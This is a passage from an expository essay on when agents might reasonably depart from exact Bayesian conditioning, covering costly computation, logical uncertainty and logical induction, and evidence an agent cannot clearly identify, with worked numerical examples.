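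In the original treatment decision, the four notes are worth 2.41 units per patient. With three notes, using the middle one for her prior, the doctor would get 1.95. With two, she could remember only the latest result and would get 1. A doctor with a complete record would approach 3 as the tests continued, because she would eventually treat all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones. The four notes are better if keeping a complete record costs over 0.59 units per patient more than keeping the notes.

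Although each credence is correct given the note, the doctor isn't conditioning on everything she has observed. Ten positives followed by two negatives leave her with a credence of 0.097. If the two negatives had come first, her final credence would have been 0.965. Conditioning on all twelve results gives more than 0.9999 in either order, because it depends only on the number of positives and negatives.

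### Moving among a few beliefs

Jakobsen's own model covers any agent that restricts itself to a subset of the possible credences, whether because of memory, computation or a habit of thinking in categories. He divides the range of possible credences into cells and assigns one representative credence to each. A "coarse Bayesian" works out which cell contains the credence that Bayes' rule gives, then adopts that cell's representative credence.

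For example, the doctor might adopt 0.05 when the Bayesian answer is below 0.15, keep her prior of 0.3 when it is between 0.15 and 0.5, and adopt 0.8 when it is above 0.5. After a positive result, she can see without dividing that the answer is above 0.5, because 24 is more than 14. Jakobsen notes that an agent may be able to eliminate cells step by step in this way without finding the exact answer.

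He shows that an agent updates like this if its rule has three properties:

- Only the relative likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis matters.
- If two signals would lead to the same credence, then so does learning that one or the other occurred.
- If the Bayesian answer is a credence that the agent sometimes adopts, the agent adopts it.

Conditioning has all three properties, while the half-step rule lacks the last one. A doctor who follows the half-step rule adopts 0.466 after a positive result, but if Bayes' rule gave 0.466 after some other test, she would move only to 0.383.

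In the original treatment decision, the coarse doctor does as well as one who conditions. Suppose instead that treating a sick patient gains 3 units and treating a healthy one loses 7, so that treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 0.7. Conditioning gives 0.632 after a positive result, so a doctor who conditions treats nobody and gets 0. The coarse doctor adopts 0.8 and treats everyone who tests positive, for an expected payoff of 0.72 − 0.98 = −0.26. Like the earlier doctor who took every positive as proof of disease, she would be better off without the test. Jakobsen finds that better evidence makes most coarse Bayesians worse off in some decisions.

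The theorem in the last section implies that a coarse Bayesian never has a higher expected payoff than an exact one, so the only reason to update coarsely is what it saves. Jakobsen doesn't include these savings in his model or explain where an agent's cells come from. He suggests that a fuller theory could limit the number of cells or penalize each one, and then look for the best arrangement.

### Is a closer approximation always better?

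Jakobsen gives an example where an agent that can't condition exactly is worse off with another credence available. This counts against the natural-seeming idea that such an agent should get as close to exact conditioning as it can. In the example, two agents have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and each will win 1 unit by betting correctly on whether it is true. The simpler agent drops to 0 if it learns that the claim is false, and otherwise stays at 0.8. The other agent can also adopt 1/3, and does so whenever the Bayesian answer is above 0 but below 0.75.

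Suppose the evidence will make the Bayesian answer 2/3 with probability 0.6, or 1 with probability 0.4. The simpler agent bets on the claim in both cases and expects to win 0.8. When the Bayesian answer is 2/3, the other agent adopts 1/3 instead, so it bets against the claim and wins only a third of the time. Overall, it expects to win 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6.

The second agent's problem is that 1/3 is further from 2/3 than 0.8 is. But even moving closer to the Bayesian answer can reduce the payoff. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.632 and treatment is worthwhile above 0.6. A doctor with a credence of 0.9 correctly treats the patient, while one at 0.55 doesn't, despite being much closer to the Bayesian answer.

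Keeping a credence close to the Bayesian one protects an agent against the worst case. Jakobsen compares agents over all decisions with payoffs up to a fixed size, and shows that the largest possible loss shrinks as the credence approaches the Bayesian one. Expected squared error behaves differently, because moving closer always reduces it. An agent can therefore have reason to use a cruder rule if it knows which decision it faces and the rule gets that decision right, but it has more reason to stay close if it doesn't know.

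An agent that has time for only a few samples may make better decisions by drawing them from the wrong distribution. Suppose a gamble loses 1,000 units with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains 1, for an expected value of about −9. An agent that imagines ten outcomes at their true frequencies has a 90% chance of never imagining the loss, in which case it will accept the gamble. If it imagines the loss half the time, it will almost always consider it, and it can correct for the exaggeration by giving the loss less weight. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people's tendency to dwell on extreme events may likewise be a sensible use of limited time.

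*Against strong bayesianism* objects more broadly to imitating the ideal step by step. An ideal Bayesian considers every possible hypothesis and never needs to revisit old evidence, because it has already worked out all the consequences. A person who tried to consider every hypothesis would waste her time, and if she never revisited old evidence, she would miss consequences she hadn't yet worked out. The essay is informal and doesn't show that approximations usually fail, but it gives a reason to judge a shortcut by how well it performs rather than by how closely it resembles conditioning.

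### The cost of choosing a procedure

Comparing procedures also takes work, and the doctor could spend longer deciding whether to calculate than the calculation would take. If she first considers whether that comparison is worthwhile, she has another decision to make, and so on without end.

Sometimes she can spread the effort of finding a rule over many patients. Someone has to work out that "treat if positive" suits this clinic, but only once. If the rule is worth 1 unit per patient and she expects to see 1,000 patients, finding it is worthwhile as long as the effort amounts to no more than 1,000 units. She may also gain little from choosing more carefully. Vul and colleagues compared agents that take a fixed number of samples with agents that stop once the evidence is strong enough. The more flexible agents did only slightly better and used about the same number of samples.

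Neither reply helps with an unfamiliar problem that will arise only once, because the agent has to stop thinking without having calculated that this is the best point to stop. An essay on the website Edge recommends a standard from artificial intelligence research called bounded optimality, which judges an agent's whole way of deciding by how well it performs given the agent's limits. This avoids the regress, because an agent can have a good procedure from training, habit or its designers without having compared it with others. However, it also weakens the claim that the agent prefers its procedure to conditioning, because an agent that has never made even a rough comparison hasn't rated one above the other, even if its procedure is the best available.

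### An excuse or a reason?

A critic could accept all these calculations and still say that they only excuse the agent. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.632 and the doctor's is 0.8, hers is wrong, even if we can't blame her for it. *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational?* (2023) argues similarly that the success of Bayesian models in cognitive science wouldn't show that people are rational by Bayesian standards, because most of these models assume that the mind uses approximations.

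That seems right about the credence, but the doctor also chose a procedure. Suppose she could calculate the exact answer in an hour, while other patients wait and some get worse. If she does the calculation, she makes a mistake by her own standards. We usually excuse people for failing to do what they should have done, but here she should not do the calculation. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* defends a test that fits this case: a theory of rationality for limited agents should tell them to think quickly about minor matters and more slowly about important ones. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)* describes the stronger view that rationality often requires people to use simple rules of thumb when those rules work well in their environment.

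The doctor has reason to use the quick procedure, but she can still regard 0.632 as the credence the evidence supports. If someone she trusted told her the exact figure, so that she didn't have to calculate it, she would use it. Her case differs from that of the risk-averse doctor, whose objection to conditioning had nothing to do with effort.

### When the cost falls

Let d be the expected value of conditioning minus that of a cheaper rule, ignoring costs. An agent that maximises expected value prefers the cheaper rule only if the extra cost of conditioning is greater than d. By the theorem in the last section, d is never negative, so the agent never prefers the cheaper rule when conditioning has no extra cost. If d is zero, as it is for "treat if positive" in the original decision, the agent prefers the cheaper rule at any extra cost and is indifferent when there is none.

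The models above behave this way. In the sampling model, with equal rewards and penalties, the best number of samples grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of action time to sample time. The agent should take 9 samples when an action takes 100 times as long as a sample, and 99 when it takes 10,000 times as long. If samples take no time, the agent should take infinitely many. Likewise, each extra note brings the doctor with a limited memory closer to the result she would get from a complete record.

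Even with faster computers, some agents still have reason not to update exactly, because their problems can grow too. An agent that conditions by brute force can handle only one more yes-or-no variable in the same time if its computer's speed doubles.

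## Can an agent improve its beliefs just by thinking?

Before the doctor divides 24 by 38, she has all the information she needs to find her new credence, but she doesn't know that it is 0.632. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Removing it by calculation takes time. A deeper problem is that the laws of probability don't allow logical uncertainty at all.

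### Certain of every calculation

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues imagine a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because we can't see its input, such as the result of a coin toss. Or we might know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it. We can remove the second kind of uncertainty by thinking, but the first requires an observation.

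Probability theory allows only the first kind. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, because there is no possible situation in which 1 + 1 = 2 and the other truth is false. So a coherent agent, one whose credences obey the laws of probability, must be as sure of every mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the agent must already be certain that it is.

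Suppose someone picks an odd number near ten billion at random and writes it on a slip of paper. About 8.7% of such numbers are prime, so before reading the slip a mathematician has a credence of 0.087 that this one is. A coherent agent could have the same credence. The mathematician then reads the number, 10,000,000,019, which is prime. Her credence stays at 0.087 because she can't tell that it's prime just by looking, whereas a coherent agent's credence would jump to 1.

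### Testing a number

The figure of 0.087 comes from the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in 23 numbers of this size is prime, or two in 23 if we count only odd numbers. She would have to try dividing by the 9,592 primes below 100,000 to find out by trial division whether the number is prime.

A randomised test is quicker. In its simplest form, she picks a random whole number from 1 to n − 1, called the base, raises it to the power n − 1, and finds the remainder on dividing by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. With base 2, for example, 2^14 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so she knows that 15 isn't prime without having found its factors. A prime also passes every round of a stronger version, the Miller–Rabin test, which adds further checks. A composite number (one that isn't prime) passes a round with a random base at most a quarter of the time.

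After one pass, her credence should therefore be at least 0.087/(0.087 + 0.913 × 1/4), or 0.276. Further passes soon make her almost certain.

| Rounds passed | Credence that the number is prime, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.603 |
| 3 | 0.859 |
| 5 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.99999 |

She has observed nothing new about the outside world. The random bases carry no information about her number, and she could take them from a list printed years ago.

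She also has reason to want this change before she begins. Suppose she can bet 1 unit at even odds that the number is prime. If she doesn't test it, she declines the bet and gets 0. If she plans to run two rounds and bet only if the number passes both, she expects at least 0.087 − 0.057 = 0.030. With ten rounds, she expects almost the full 0.087. Testing helps her for the same reason that free evidence helped the doctor. She doesn't expect testing to raise her credence on average, because she thinks the number will probably fail a round, and her credence would then drop to 0.

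### Credences that change with thought

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Good himself recognised in a 1950 work that full coherence requires logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of every logical truth, and he proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested another weaker condition. Roughly, an agent that has proved that A implies B must give B at least the probability of A, but it need not do so before it has the proof. The mathematician may then hold a credence of 0.087 until she finds a proof, and change it when she does.

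Hacking also wanted to weaken the betting argument for coherence. That argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together lose money whatever happens. In 1990 Ellery Eells pointed out that a bookmaker can make one just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't. For example, the mathematician would gladly sell for 0.10 a ticket that pays 1 if 10,000,000,019 is prime. Since the number is prime, she loses 0.90 in every possible situation. But this loss is weak evidence that she is irrational, because she lacked only a calculation that the bookmaker had done.

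Garrabrant and colleagues find Hacking's method unsatisfactory because it doesn't determine what the agent should believe before it has a proof. If the mathematician only has to respect the implications she has proved, a credence of 0.5 is as acceptable as 0.087, even though 0.087 is clearly better for someone who knows how common primes are.

### Preferring a program's answer

Like the earlier agent with the factoring program, the mathematician can prefer a program's answer to her own credence. *Reflective Bayesianism* describes this using a probability distribution whose description includes running the program. For instance, she can write down the instruction "give probability 1 to 'n is prime' if trial division finds no factor, and 0 otherwise". The instruction fixes her credence, but she doesn't know what that credence is until she runs the program.

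Demski sees no way to justify the empiricist objection that only observation can bring new information, unless the agent has unlimited computing power. Such an agent would already have done all the thinking that could help.

The mathematician can prefer this update even though conditioning is the best rule by her own prior. The proof that conditioning is best adds up payoffs over possible worlds, and 10,000,000,019 is prime in all of them. The rule with the lowest expected penalty is therefore to be certain from the start that it is prime. This counts as an available rule because it gives the same credence whatever the evidence. The ranking of the rules is correct, but she can't use it without already knowing the answer. Demski describes a gap of this kind between the average an agent would get by sampling from its prior and the agent's own estimate of that average. Conditioning is best by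 the first, but the agent has to rely on the second when it decides whether to think.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that we can't usefully score credences in a single mathematical statement, because the best credence is always 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. We should instead score a method over a whole class of questions. For example, if a mathematician is asked whether random odd numbers near ten billion are prime and always answers 0.087, the average squared error is 0.079. With ten rounds of primality testing, the error falls below one in a million. MacFie sets a limit on computation and looks for the method that scores best within it. Raising the limit may change which method is best, so computing power has the role that information has in ordinary conditioning.

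### Virtual evidence

The mathematician can also update using only the strength of her evidence. When her credence is 0.087, the odds that the number is prime are 1 to 10.5. A prime is at least four times as likely as a composite to pass a round, so each pass multiplies the odds by at least 4. After one pass the odds are 4 to 10.5, a credence of 0.276 again. After ten passes they are about 100,000 to 1.

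*Radical Probabilism* recommends this method, which it calls virtual evidence, even where no event in the agent's model corresponds to the evidence. The agent doesn't need the prior probability for the evidence that conditioning would require. It needs only a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued for the same method. It suits advice from experts whose reasons we can't follow. In Demski's example, someone wonders whether humans or aliens made an ancient artefact, and starts with odds of 3 to 1 for humans. A metallurgist's tests favour humans by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's judgement favours aliens by 2 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds by both likelihood ratios gives 6 to 1 for humans.

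Virtual evidence also has the advantage over Jeffrey conditioning that the order of updates doesn't matter. Demski gives an example of two claims, each with a credence of 0.5, that have a 60% chance of sharing the same truth value. If we use Jeffrey conditioning to move the second claim to 0.6 and then the first to 0.6, the second ends up at 0.615. If we reverse the order, the first ends up at 0.615 instead. But if we apply a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 to each claim, in either order, both end up at 0.619.

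However, it is easy to count virtual evidence twice. If the mathematician runs the test again with the same base, the number is sure to pass again, so she shouldn't multiply her odds by another 4. In an ordinary probability model, she could check whether two results are independent. Virtual evidence isn't part of the model, so she has to judge independence another way. Demski admits that independence is "a bit murky" here.

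Virtual evidence also puts almost no limit on how an agent may change its mind, because with suitable ratios it can describe any change of credences that doesn't raise a credence of 0. Demski imagines a pill that rearranges a person's beliefs arbitrarily. We could describe the pill's effects as virtual evidence, but the person would have no reason to take it. She has reason to accept an update only if she trusts the process that produced it, as the mathematician trusts the primality test.

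### Is she just conditioning on the result?

A defender of Bayes' rule can reply that the mathematician did learn something, namely that the test returned "pass". On this view, using the test's worst-case error rate, she began with a credence of 0.087 in "prime and passes", 0.228 in "composite and passes" and 0.685 in "composite and fails". When the number passes, she conditions on that result, and her credence that the number is prime becomes 0.087/0.315, or 0.276.

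This reply requires a prior that gives a pass a probability of 0.315, but a coherent agent who knows the number and the base can't have that prior. Whether 10,000,000,019 passes the test with base 2 is a question of arithmetic, and it does pass. She is therefore certain of the result before she runs the test, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

Running the test on a computer doesn't help, even though what appears on the screen is a fact about the outside world and the mathematician may be unsure what she will see. A coherent agent who knows the program and trusts the machine is already certain that the screen will show "pass". If it has some doubt about the machine, seeing "pass" gives it evidence that the machine works, but it learns nothing about the number because it already knew that the number was prime.

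The defender could give up full coherence and say only that the mathematician conditions within a small model that leaves out the connections she hasn't worked out. That seems a fair description of what she does, and Bayes' rule works well within such a model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats an AI system's claims about its own ideal probabilities similarly. According to the paper, the system's data already settle these claims, but its limited computing power should lead it to give them probabilities between 0 and 1.

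Still, a small model needs a list of possible results and a probability for each. A primality test supplies both, but much mathematical thinking doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. They felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. But nobody had started with a list of the proofs mathematicians might find and the probability of each if the conjecture were true. *Radical Probabilism* therefore denies that thinking longer always reduces to conditioning on the output of a computation.

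### A market in mathematical claims

If an agent can't be fully coherent, we need some other standard for its credences. Garrabrant and colleagues propose one that treats credences as prices. Each mathematical sentence is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the agent publishes a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and adds them to a list.

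The agent faces traders, which are computer programs that turn the history of prices into a set of orders each day. A trader's daily running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. We value its holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the basic rules of logic and the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

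Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the list contains "A or B" but neither A nor B, and the prices are 20 cents for A and 30 cents for B. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences is true.

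The standard therefore resembles a ban on Dutch books, but only on those that a program could find in reasonable time and repeat for unlimited profit. The mathematician doesn't fail this standard just because the bookmaker happened to know that 10,000,000,019 is prime.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. Their program combines a growing number of traders into one and, each day, looks for prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain. For such prices to exist, a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. A trader who could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever it was true and sell it whenever it was false would profit at any price. If the trader's orders have to change smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither.

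From this one standard they derive several guarantees:

- The price of each sentence settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The limiting prices are coherent, with a price of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.
- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the agent learns to price them near 1 as they come up, however long their proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The agent eventually expects one of these outputs for each new input, long before it could run the program to check.
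- If no fast method can predict the remote digits of π, the agent's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its future credences more than its present ones. It thus approves in advance of changes that come from further thought, even though it doesn't get its new credences by conditioning the old ones on the theorems proved that day. If we add a new axiom and condition the credences on it, however, the results still meet the standard for a logical inductor.

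The guarantees concern the long run. An agent could set absurd prices for the first million days and still be a logical inductor, so our mathematician can't use the standard to decide what to believe about 10,000,000,019 today. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and say that it wastes computing power and has no method for picking out the questions worth thinking about.

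Logical induction remains an influential proposal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, offers it as "one answer" to logical uncertainty and suggests using it in programs that decide whether to cooperate with another program by searching for a proof that the other will cooperate. A search with a time limit either finds the proof or doesn't, but a logical inductor could supply a credence while the search is still running.

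### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from decisions instead of credences. Their agent faces one decision after another and considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent chooses an option and estimates what it will get. It has to meet two requirements:

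- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep trying its advice, and the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount, which the agent always receives if it follows the recommendation. Another recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays more than that on average. The agent can't keep rejecting either hypothesis, so its estimate of its reward must eventually be at least 0.5 or the sure payment, whichever is higher. Since it mustn't overestimate, it has to earn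 that much too. It therefore learns to take a sure payment of 0.6 and to refuse one of 0.4.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by having it hold an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the actual reward. Hypotheses that bid too much run out of money, though each gets a small allowance so that it can bid again. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

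The agent doesn't need a prior over mathematical facts, and it never updates by conditioning. But it isn't guaranteed to do well on any particular decision. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could have coherent credences like those a logical inductor approaches.

### With unlimited computation

If the mathematician could do any calculation instantly, she would know that 10,000,000,019 is prime as soon as she read it, and she would learn nothing from the randomised test. MacFie remarks that the problem disappears if we allow arbitrary computations. This seems right for any question that a program can settle. An agent prefers to change its credences by thinking only if it still has calculations to do.

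Even unlimited ordinary computing power wouldn't make an agent certain of every mathematical truth. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider credences that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic that defined these credences would also define arithmetical truth, because the true sentences would be exactly those with probability 1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. Since a formula can describe anything a program computes, no program can produce such credences.

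Mercier and colleagues then weaken the requirement by defining the probabilities in terms of what an agent can prove from its axioms instead of what is true. A formula can define such credences, but still no program can compute them, so a logical inductor only approaches coherence. A faster computer would get through the inductor's days, or time steps, more quickly, but the inductor would not be fully coherent on any of them.

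Another difficulty is that some facts depend on the agent's own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the first, and otherwise pays 0. Suppose the agent follows a fixed program, knows every logical fact, including what it will choose, and always takes the better option. If it will choose the first, the second pays 1. If it will choose the second, that option pays only 0. Either way the other option pays more, so no such agent can exist, whatever its computing power. An agent that learns by auction starts without this knowledge, and in the long run it takes the guaranteed 0.5 almost every time.

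## What if the agent cannot tell exactly what it has learned?

After the doctor reads a clear test strip, she knows the result and knows that it is what she has learned. Evidence is transparent when an agent who has it is always certain that it is what she has learned. The proofs for conditioning rely on transparency because they assume that the agent responds to a piece of evidence exactly when it is true. Without that assumption, an agent who conditions can do worse, judged by her own prior, than one who never looks at the evidence.

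### A dial across the ward

The doctor glances at a dial on the far side of a ward. Its pointer is at position 1, 2 or 3, and she gives each a credence of 1/3. From that distance she can tell the two end positions apart, but can't tell either from the middle one. So if the pointer is at 1, she learns that it is at 1 or 2. If it is at 3, she learns that it is at 2 or 3, and if it is at 2, she learns nothing.

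At position 2 she can't work out where the pointer is by noticing that she has learned nothing, because she doesn't know what she has learned. When the pointer is at 1, she can't rule out that it is at 2, so she can't rule out that she has learned nothing.

The dial is a small version of an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which someone glimpses a distant clock with no markings. In *Accurate Updating* (Schultheis 2025), if the clock shows 4:05, she might learn that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06, and if it shows 4:06, that the time is between 4:05 and 4:07. What she learns depends on where the hand is, so if she can't tell exactly where it is, she can't tell exactly what she has learned.

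The table shows what happens to the doctor's credence that the pointer is at 2.

| Pointer | What she learns | Credence in "2" if she conditions | Squared error | Squared error if she ignores the dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1 or 2" | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| 2 | nothing | 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 3 | "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| Average | | | 0.315 | 0.222 |

Her credence in "2" rises only when "2" is false. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins 1.1 if the pointer is at 2 and loses 1 otherwise. If the pointer is at 1 or 3, her credence in "2" is 1/2, so she accepts the bet and loses. If the pointer is at 2, her credence is 1/3, so she declines a bet she would have won. Before looking, she can work out that her expected loss is 2/3, so she would pay up to that much not to see the dial.

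The best single credence to hold across positions 1 and 2 together is 1/2, but she holds it at position 1 and not at position 2. The proof for conditioning wrongly assumes that she holds it at both. The problem isn't due to trouble calculating or aversion to risk.

### When looking does no harm

Opaque (that is, non-transparent) evidence doesn't always do this much damage. In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) discusses someone who is about to open her eyes and may seem to see her hand. Either the hand is there, or a demon is deceiving her. On one view of perception, if the hand is there, she learns that it is, but if the demon is deceiving her, she learns only that she seems to see a hand.

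Suppose she is certain to have the experience and thinks the hand is as likely to be there as not. Conditioning raises her credence in the hand to 1 if it is there and leaves it at 0.5 if it isn't. Her expected future credence is therefore 0.75, though her present credence is 0.5. This violates the martingale property, which requires an agent's present credence to equal her expected future credence.

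But looking helps her. If the hand is there, she reaches the truth, and if it isn't, her credence doesn't change. Her expected squared error therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and in any decision she does at least as well as she would have done without looking.

The economist John Geanakoplos (1989), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, extended decision theory to agents who make errors in processing information. Three of the conditions named there separate the hand from the dial:

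- Nondelusion: whatever the agent learns is true.
- Knowing that you know: if the agent learns E, then in every possibility that E leaves open she would also have learned E, or something that implies it.
- Nestedness: any two things she might learn either exclude each other, or one implies the other.

The hand example meets all three conditions, but the dial example meets only nondelusion. When the dial is at position 1, the doctor learns "1 or 2". That is compatible with the dial being at position 2, where she would not have learned "1 or 2". Also, "1 or 2" overlaps with "2 or 3", but neither implies the other.

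We can see why the three conditions keep looking from lowering an agent's expected payoff by building up her choices in stages. At first, she takes the option she would choose without looking, whatever the possibility. We then consider the broadest pieces of evidence she might get. By nestedness these don't overlap, so within each we can switch her to the option that looks best given that evidence, without affecting the others. No switch lowers her expected payoff. We then do the same for the narrower pieces of evidence inside each one, until none are left. In every possibility, she now has the option that looks best given the narrowest evidence true there. Nondelusion and knowing that you know guarantee that this is the evidence she actually has, so these are the choices that conditioning leads her to make. Her expected payoff is therefore at least as high as it would be without looking.

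The procedure fails immediately with the dial. If the doctor accepted the bet at both positions in "1 or 2", she would gain 1.1 at one and lose 1 at the other, a small profit on average, but she accepts it only at the position where she loses.

### Conditioning on having learned it

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that an agent who learns only E should expect the greatest accuracy from conditioning on "I learned E" instead of on E. Under the definition used here, this update is non-Bayesian because she conditions on something other than the proposition she learned.

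The proof reuses the theorem of Greaves and Wallace. The things an agent might learn may overlap, as "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" do. But exactly one proposition of the form "E is everything I learned" will be true, so these propositions form a partition. The theorem holds for any partition, and applying it to this one gives Schoenfield's rule. The rule agrees with ordinary conditioning if the agent is certain in advance that she will learn each possible E if and only if it is true, but can differ from it otherwise.

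Schoenfield argues that an agent can easily fail to have that certainty. Someone about to turn on her radio may think that she could learn that it is raining in Singapore, but that it could also be raining there without her learning it, because she might hear only static. Suppose her credence that the radio works is 1/2, whether or not it is raining in Singapore. If she then learns only that it is raining there, conditioning on the rain leaves that credence at 1/2, which is absurd. Conditioning instead on "I learned from the radio that it is raining" makes her certain that the radio works.

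A defender of ordinary conditioning can say that, besides learning about the weather, the agent learned that the radio reported rain, or at least that she seemed to hear such a report. Schoenfield replies that this defence needs two strong claims. The first is that people learn directly only about their own experiences, though small children seem to learn about the world without having the concept of an experience. The second is that nobody can have an experience of the relevant sort without learning that she has it. But a listener might hear a reporter pause slightly before the word "Singapore" and not notice the pause.

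### Could she follow the rule?

Schoenfield's rule gives the doctor a squared error of zero at every position of the dial. She learns "1 or 2" only at position 1, so when she learns it, she becomes certain that the pointer is at 1. When she learns nothing, she becomes certain that it is at 2. In the other example, the woman whom the demon deceives becomes certain that she has no hand.

These results are suspiciously good. The rule makes an agent certain of what she learned every time, but the dial was supposed to be a case where the doctor can't tell. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman rejected a similar rule for this reason. He thought we should compare only rules that the agent can competently carry out.

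Schoenfield has two replies. First, it is hard to say which rules those are. If we go by the agent's real abilities, she may have no way of knowing which rule is best for her. If we go by her beliefs about her abilities, we get strange results. For example, a mother might reasonably expect that she will be unable to help thinking her child the best player on the team. If she can in fact see that the child is mediocre, her earlier expectation surely doesn't oblige her to ignore what she sees.

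Second, Schoenfield says that the rule requires nothing unusual of an ideal agent. We already require such an agent to be certain of everything that follows from her evidence, however hard it is to work out. To condition on "I learned E", she likewise only has to put "I learned that" in front of E and condition on the result. An agent who is perfect at processing information should be able to do this even if she isn't perfect at acquiring it.

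The second reply is less convincing for the dial than for the radio. A perfect calculator can work out E's consequences because E entails them. But "1 or 2" doesn't entail "I learned '1 or 2'", so the doctor can't calculate one from the other. If something in her responds differently at each position and she can rely on it, then she can tell the positions apart, and we described the case wrongly. If she can't rely on it, she may still wish she could follow Schoenfield's rule instead of conditioning, just as she might wish for perfect eyesight.

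### Confidence on demand

In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) looks for a rule that such an agent could use. Externalists here think that you can't always tell from your evidence what your evidence is. Gallow argues that they can't keep conditioning, and uses a game with three cups to show why.

A ball is under one of the cups, each equally likely, and you guess cup 2. Your opponent will then show you that cup 1 or cup 3 is empty. Suppose that all you will learn is "not 1" or "not 3", and not which of these you have learned. Conditioning on either raises your credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. You know this before anyone touches a cup. (In the well-known Monty Hall problem, the contestant does know which door the host has opened. If the host picks at random when he has a choice, conditioning on that fact leaves the contestant's first guess at 1/3.)

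The philosopher Bernhard Salow used this pattern to show how you could deceive yourself. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and your credence that you are is 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if you are popular and otherwise to toss a coin between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows you an empty cup other than cup 2, and your credence that you are popular rises to 1/2. Each repetition doubles the odds, so your credence then rises to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, whether or not you are popular.

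Salow concludes that we must always be able to tell what our evidence is, so nobody can run the experiment. Gallow accepts that the experiment is possible and rejects conditioning instead. Either way, someone who could run it would have no reason to want to condition on the result, because by her own prior, conditioning after a single round raises her expected squared error from 0.222 to 0.25.

To find a replacement, Gallow imagines a person in a room with a screen and four buttons. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button sets her credences to values that she chose in advance. But her hands shake, so she sometimes hits a neighbouring button without ever finding out. The screen stands for her experience and the buttons for her responses to it. She can choose what each button does even though she can't choose to respond correctly every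 time.

The best choice allows for her mistakes. Write "I respond to E" for pressing the button that belongs to E. That button should set her credence in any claim A to

the sum, over each F that experience might teach her, of P(A | experience taught F) × P(experience taught F | I respond to E)

Suppose the four numbers are equally likely, and she presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbouring button 10%. Then, if she presses button 2, she should have a credence of 0.8 that the screen showed 2, and 0.1 for each of 1 and 3. The rule always has the martingale property, so nobody could use it for Salow's recipe. If she is certain to respond correctly, the rule becomes Schoenfield's.

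### How reliable does she have to be?

We can apply these rules to the dial. Suppose the doctor identifies what she has learned with the same reliability at every position. When she gets it wrong at position 1 or 3, she thinks she has learned nothing. When she gets it wrong at position 2, she is equally likely to think she has learned "1 or 2" or "2 or 3". The table gives the expected squared error of her credence in "2".

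| Rule | Always right | Right 80% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the dial | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Condition on what she thinks she learned | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.268 |
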